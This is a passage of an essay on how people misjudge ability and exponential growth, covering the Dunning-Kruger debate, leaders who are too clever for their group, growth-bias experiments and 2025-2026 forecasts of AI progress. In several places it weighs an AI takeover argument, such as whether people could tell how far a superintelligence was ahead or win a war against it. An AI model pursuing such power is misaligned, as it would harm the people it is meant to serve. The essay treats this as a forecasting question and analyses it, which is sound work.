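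self-rated percentile = 66 + 0.25 × (real percentile − 50)

Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average. For that score, the line predicts a self-rating of about 57, and they gave themselves 58. We can explain this by supposing that everyone tended to guess high and nobody knew their rank well, without assuming that the weakest students had a special blindness.

Kruger and Dunning replied that if regression were the only cause, the top quarter would be as far off as the bottom quarter. But a general tendency to guess 16 points too high makes the errors uneven. Regression alone would make the bottom quarter's guesses about 28 points too high and the top quarter's about 28 too low. Adding the 16 points changes these errors to about 44 too high and 12 too low.

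Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, stress that the scale has limits, so someone at the very bottom can't underestimate themselves. Scientific American makes the related criticism that comparing ranks instead of scores greatly exaggerates the error of the bottom quarter.

*Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (2008), by Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues including Dunning and Kruger, defended the original explanation with evidence from outside the laboratory. At a college debating tournament, the weakest teams lost nearly four out of five debates but thought they were winning almost 60%. Teams didn't learn the results during the rounds studied, so they had to judge the gap from the arguments they heard.

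A later study, *Skill and self-knowledge*, removed one source of regression to the mean by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. Less skilled people still overrated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.53 between skill and error in judging relative performance. But differences in people's ability to monitor their own performance explained almost none of this pattern, which counts against Kruger and Dunning's theory.

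The chess data also count against the theory, although they support the pattern. Low-rated players exaggerated their strength most, and this is less likely to be a statistical artifact because a rating based on many games contains much less noise than a short test and most weak players are far from the bottom of the scale. Yet these players had been told their ratings and could repeat them, so they weren't unaware of their weakness in the way the theory requires. Simons draws the same conclusion from bridge. Some of the difference between low- and high-rated players could still be statistical, since low-rated players have often played fewer games and have less settled ratings.

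Dunning thinks expertise still matters. In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, he and Carmen Sanchez describe a "beginner's bubble", in which novices start out cautious but become overconfident after a little experience. The John Templeton Foundation describes experiments by Yuhan Han and Dunning in which experts in climate science, statistics and investment were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. The experts were better calibrated overall because they were right more often. This may help explain why specialists were so certain about Ukraine in 2022.

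### How well observers judge intelligence

Strangers can judge intelligence well within the ordinary human range. In a 2004 study, Peter Borkenau and colleagues filmed 600 people in 15 short situations and had observers rate them. The observers' intelligence ratings strongly predicted test scores, and how well someone read short sentences aloud was an especially good clue.

Fluency with language is a clue to differences among people, but many adults read simple sentences perfectly, so that task can't separate an able person from a brilliant one. A language model can produce fluent sentences whatever its other abilities are.

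Observers also use confidence to judge ability. In 1News' *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), researchers argue that self-belief does signal ability, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. As people compete to appear capable, their confidence becomes excessive but remains informative. Observers who know this can discount everyone's claims by a similar amount, but this only works if the person or machine making the claim exaggerates about as much as others do.

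Dunning and Jeremy Cone found that people are better at spotting who knows less than they do than who knows more. They call this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose a judge knows the right answers to half the questions on a test and marks other people's answers correct only when they match the judge's own. An expert who gets everything right receives 50%. Someone who gets 60% right receives about 30%, if their mistakes rarely match the judge's. The judge therefore sees a gap of 20 points instead of 40. By the same method, the judge would give themselves 100%.

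Real judges are less stubborn than this and can learn from explanations. They can also see who wins when a task has a clear result. A weak chess player may not understand a grandmaster's moves but can recognize the checkmate. People are therefore most likely to underestimate superior ability in areas such as strategy, where good and bad plans can look alike for years.

### Leaders who are too clever for their group

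Even when people notice that someone is very able, they may not follow them. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Dean Keith Simonton had published in 1985. It assumes that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader may challenge them. If *x* is how many standard deviations the leader is above the group's average, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the group below that level, then

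influence = [Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*x*)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow them. The second is the share who are more intelligent. Influence peaks at *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points). At three standard deviations, influence is only about a tenth of its peak because few people could understand the leader, even though few could challenge them.

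The researchers gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in 30 countries and collected ratings of their leadership from the people around them. They assumed a typical subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, which was statistically compatible with the prediction. According to the British Psychological Society, the decline was clear beyond an IQ of 128. The cleverest managers showed less of the good leadership styles but no more of the harmful ones.

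These ratings measure how managers seemed to others, not how well their teams performed. Only about 3% of the population has an IQ above 128, so the decline is probably also based on fairly few managers.

The theory assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could simplify their message and everyone accepted the result, more intelligence would never reduce influence. AI models seem able to do this, at least in writing, since they changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A superintelligence might therefore avoid the problem that held back the cleverest managers, though short conversations with strangers differ from years of leading a team.

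### Hard tasks and the opposite error

In *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (2007), Don Moore and Deborah Small found that people tend to place themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. Their explanation is that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's.

Suppose you expect everyone to score about 6 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard, and both you and the average person score 2. You can tell it went badly, so you guess you scored 3. You have less evidence about others, so your guess for them stays closer to what you expected, perhaps 4. You have overestimated your score by one point but still think you are below average.

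Rose and Windschitl (2008) describe the same pattern in trivia contests. People were too optimistic about winning when the category was easy and much too pessimistic when it was hard, as with European politics or home insurance. They thought about how badly they would do and neglected that their opponent would do badly too.

This error could lead people to overestimate an AI's power. Someone who finds it hard to imagine how people would win a war against an AI may forget that taking over the world would also be hard for the AI. But the trivia players faced the same questions as opponents much like themselves, whereas a task that is very hard for people might be easy for a superintelligence. In that case, pessimism about people's chances would be justified.

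Some apparent overplacement isn't an error. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) discusses an argument by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra. Suppose 80% of people pass a test, including everyone in the top half for ability. A person who knows only that they passed has a 62.5% chance (50 in 80) of being in the top half, so all 80% can reasonably say they are probably better than the median. Later experiments found some overplacement that this argument couldn't explain. The argument also doesn't explain the chess results well, because those players had precise ratings instead of a pass or fail.

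### Gaps beyond the human range

The biases in these experiments are small compared with the gaps assumed in the argument about AI. Overrating oneself by 89 points matters a lot against an equal, but against an opponent 800 points stronger it raises the score a player would expect only from 1% to 1.6%. People who misjudged a superintelligence by the same fixed amount would still know who was likely to win. Underestimating every gap by a constant share would matter more, because the error would grow with the gap, but none of these studies measured judgments about gaps as large as those in the argument about AI.

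Odds chess comes closer because it involves a superhuman player. But the many people who wrongly expected Komodo to beat Smerdon may have underrated his extra knight rather than overrated the engine's skill.

Losing to a much stronger player also reveals little about how much stronger they are. A person who loses 100 games in a row can be fairly confident that their expected score is below 3%, which puts the opponent at least 600 points ahead. The real lead could be 800 points or 1,600, and they would need hundreds or thousands more games to find out. Chess avoids this problem with a chain of players, in which beginners play club players, club players play masters, and engines play other engines. Nobody has such a chain for strategy or politics, so someone who kept losing to a superior AI in those areas could tell that it was ahead but not by how much.

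## Estimates of exponential growth and of AI progress

AI is improving fast, so anyone comparing it with people has to estimate how quickly the gap is changing as well as how large it is. This matters less in chess, where ratings change slowly and a gap stays roughly the same from one year to the next. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by a constant percentage in each period. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

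Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the classic experiment in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people an imaginary index of pollution:

| 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 |

Participants then gave an intuitive guess at the index for 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series should reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of them guessed less than half of that, and in some versions of the task about two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

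A simple model fits these guesses well, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution series *b* is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue the series as if it grew by 22% a year instead of 172%, and they would guess about 400 for 1979. As the paper's title says, showing people more of the series didn't help.

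The way growth is presented affects people's estimates of it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many people would have a disease after 30 days if cases grew by 9% a day. The right answer was about 13,000. People who saw the daily growth rate gave a median answer of 5,000, and 65% guessed too low. People who saw the doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000, and 41% guessed too low.

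The scale of a graph also affects how people estimate exponential growth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news, participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* still badly underestimated it, most of all on graphs with an ordinary scale. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people underestimated future growth on an ordinary graph but overestimated it on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

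### Large differences that look small

People also misjudge quantities that aren't growing. In *Public Perceptions of Energy Consumption and Savings* (2010), Shahzeen Attari and her colleagues told 505 Americans that a 100-watt light bulb uses 100 units of energy in an hour, then asked how much other appliances use. Participants slightly overestimated small appliances and greatly underestimated large ones. Across all items, their estimates were too low by an average factor of 2.8. *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings* (Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 14 studies of household electricity and found the same pattern.

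Shane Frederick and colleagues objected that the light bulb had pulled people's estimates towards 100 units, and that a different reference appliance would have produced different estimates. Uncertainty could also explain some of the pattern, because someone who doesn't know how much energy a clothes dryer uses will probably give a middling answer.

Compression of this kind can be written as

perceived ratio = (true ratio)^k

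with *k* below 1. If *k* is ½, an appliance that uses 100 times as much energy as another seems to use ten times as much, and one that uses 10,000 times as much seems to use 100 times as much. A person who compressed differences in capability this way would know that a superintelligence was ahead but would greatly underestimate its lead. Nobody can test this directly, because energy has units and general intelligence doesn't.

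### Meikle's experiments on judgments of AI

The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes a 2024 paper by Nathan Meikle, a professor of business, and Bryan Bonner that reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. They concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that people reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. Rejecting a conclusion because it is unwelcome is a form of motivated reasoning.

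The university's page also makes an error that shows how hard exponential growth is to check by intuition. Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and the page values the penny at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. The penny passes 184 billion dollars on the 45th doubling.

The designs and effect sizes here come from Meikle's dissertation on the same subject, Meikle (2018), *Unaware or Unaccepting*, which reports six studies. One of them measured growth bias directly. It asked 455 people how much $1 in a bank would be worth after 20 and 40 years, and told them to guess without calculating. These are the results for 20 years at four of the six interest rates:

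| Yearly growth | Correct amount | Guessed too low | Median error, as a share of the correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | 55% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | 76% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | 99% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | 98% |

At the higher rates, the typical guess was almost useless. But this study was about bank interest, and only two of the others had people estimate when AI would be able to do a particular task.

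In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would manage various tasks, or when they had already done so. For four tasks that he counted as already achieved, the median answers ranged from 2020 to 2030. An AI had beaten professional poker players that January, for example, but the median answer for poker was 2020, and 7% said it would never happen. This is good evidence that people hadn't kept up with the news. It doesn't show that growth bias was the reason, since someone who never reads about poker programs would make the same mistake even if AI were improving slowly. Meikle was also too generous to AI in counting cancer diagnosis as achieved in 2016. He apparently relied on reports about IBM's Watson, which later disappointed many of the doctors who tried it.

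The other study asked 388 people for forecasts and compared them with earlier surveys of AI experts. Ordinary people gave earlier median dates than the experts, although Meikle had predicted that they would expect slower progress. Their median date for a 50% chance of an AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, it was 2030, compared with 2040. If growth bias strongly affected forecasts of AI, ordinary people should have given later dates than the experts.

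The remaining three studies tested motivated reasoning. The effects were real but small:

- 802 people chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans or with chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years later. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.29 when the comparison was with humans and 4.54 when it was with chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.
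- 639 people rated predictions about technology in 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 when they came with a benefit and 3.66 when they came with a harm such as mass unemployment. The harm lowered agreement by 0.39 standard deviations.
- 909 people rated a prediction that computers would either help with essentially all jobs or replace people in them. Agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations.

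People may have had good reasons for some of these answers. Even without wishful thinking, it is easier to believe that computers will far surpass chimpanzees than that they will far surpass humans. One implication people had to rate, "600,000 times more intelligent", also has no clear meaning. In the 2060 study, agreement fell when a harm was added but not when a benefit was. This fits wishful thinking, but people may also have thought mass unemployment was less likely than extra leisure. Meikle also expected growth bias to be worse when the consequences were unpleasant, but the last study found no significant evidence of this (p = 0.28).

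### Who underestimated AI after 2024

Real forecasters can use a calculator and take their time, so their record is a better test of whether people underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd says it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

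| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
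| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | solution announced in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The last row is the most striking. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of these seven famous problems, chosen in 2000, by the end of 2027. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

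*AI 2027*, the forecast Kokotajlo co-wrote, seemed extreme when it came out. Overall, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

Todd's rows are less independent than they look, because the same advances in training improved mathematics, programming and sales, so the record is closer to one big surprise than to five. Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median survey forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test.

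Many people were also overconfident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. He reports in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that, on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could turn out right.

### Growth bias or a faster trend

Forecasters may have made these errors because they misjudged a steady exponential trend, or because they judged it correctly and it then sped up. The best evidence for telling these apart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons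 of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Suppose someone in March 2025 had tried to predict the horizon 20 months later. They could have started from GPT-4, released in March 2023, which managed tasks of about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The horizon had therefore grown 15-fold in two years.

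| Method | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add the same number of minutes each month | 1.8 hours |
| Keep growing by the same percentage | 9.5 hours |
| METR's measurement | up to 27 hours |

A forecaster with extreme growth bias, who drew a straight line, would have guessed too low by a factor of 15, and one who extrapolated the trend perfectly would still have been too low by a factor of almost three. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but it shows that a forecast could have been far too low with or without growth bias.

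Careful forecasters mostly seem to have missed the speed-up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from a time horizon of about five hours early in 2026 and calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. It raised the estimate to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend. Soon afterward, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, half the year-end forecast. The calculation had no growth bias, and the forecast may not even have been much too low, since METR's November estimate was 27 hours, though on different tasks.

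*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, which means the doubling time fell from roughly 7.6 months to 3.6. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November doubling time was still 3.6 months.

Todd's explanation of his own misses includes both causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on an exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. This second mistake is close to growth bias. He says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. However, test scores follow an exponential only while they are low, because no model can score above 100%.

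In April 2026 it was still reasonable to doubt the acceleration. Lee pointed out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from five to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, has since reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

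METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range: 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI to do AI research, although Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

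The faster trend therefore better explains the specialists' error, since they work with doubling times and logarithmic charts, which reduced or even reversed growth bias in the laboratory. Growth bias may explain more of the public's error. But superforecasters are good with numbers and were off by about as much as the public, so their error probably had another cause, such as a general habit of expecting slow change, which works well when forecasting elections and wars.

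### Why people misread what AI can do now

A forecast also needs a starting point, and people find it hard to judge what current AI can do. We expect a person who can solve a difficult equation to manage simple arithmetic, and we are usually right. The same expectation is much less reliable for AI.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalize, covering 79 kinds of task. Participants saw whether a person or model had answered one question correctly, then judged whether the same person or model would get another question right. Their judgments were consistent enough that a language model could learn to predict them. The researchers then worked out which questions people would trust various models to answer. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as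 GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on those questions, because their good answers had encouraged people to rely on them for questions they still got wrong.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found the same habit in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024). People expected AI to do worse on mathematics questions that humans find hard, and they treated a failure on an easy question as strong evidence of low ability. The AI's results were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was also unlike anything a person would say.

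Both papers are out of date as descriptions of AI, since the models they tested are several generations old and today's models seldom fail at simple arithmetic. People's habit of judging a whole system by one result has probably changed less. It can lead them to dismiss a strong system after one silly mistake or to think it can do anything after one brilliant proof.

A 2025 experiment by METR showed that people can misjudge AI even after hours of using it. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. But people who can't tell whether a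 tool is helping them will also struggle to notice when it improves.

AI's remaining weaknesses are becoming harder to see. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* argues that the best models' gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A casual user could once catch a model's mistakes by asking it something easy, but now it often takes an expert to notice that a polished report has missed the point.

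### Where expectations ran too high

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. In October the two leading models averaged 65% on these tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary test scores can mislead because test makers choose tasks that are easy to grade, often compare models with older models instead of people, and sometimes publish tests that developers then train for.

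*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they couldn't have been relied on to check it.

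METR's results have a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest how far a time horizon can overstate real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided:

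| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, as METR assumes, these figures put the 50% horizon in October at about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But they imply that the horizon had been doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's rate. Someone could therefore overestimate what AI can do today and still be right about how fast it is improving.

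Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on real work and the forecasts is widening. He says OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. This matters for the takeover argument because long plans depend on reliability. Naam doesn't have comparable data from Anthropic, which hasn't published equally detailed figures.

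Freelance work is a harder test still. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges rated an AI's finished project, such as an animation or an architectural design, as at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A sceptic can cite the five projects in six that it still failed, and someone worried about growth can cite the sixfold rise in the success rate.

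### Better AI and more powerful AI

Predicting that AI will improve quickly is different from predicting that it will transform the world. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks the people who predicted fast improvement have clearly been right, which makes him more puzzled that growth, jobs and daily life have changed so little. Todd's record shows the same difference. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now.

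An older analysis by Open Philanthropy found that people in a tournament with prize money on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and the number of research papers.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists overestimated the effects of a real advance. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he gave two reasons for the mistake. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read scans. He estimates that regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so he was much closer to right about what the programs would be able to do.

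Neither the experiments nor the forecasting record provides much evidence about how much power superior intelligence would give an AI. Meikle's experiments didn't test whether an AI only slightly smarter than us could be dangerous. He told the University of Kansas that it could, because a little extra intelligence put humans above chimpanzees, but he was repeating the argument from other apes. FrontierMath measures whether a model can solve a problem when no opponent is trying to stop it. Revenue is the closest to power of anything Todd scored, and forecasters underestimated it, but people still run the companies that receive the money.
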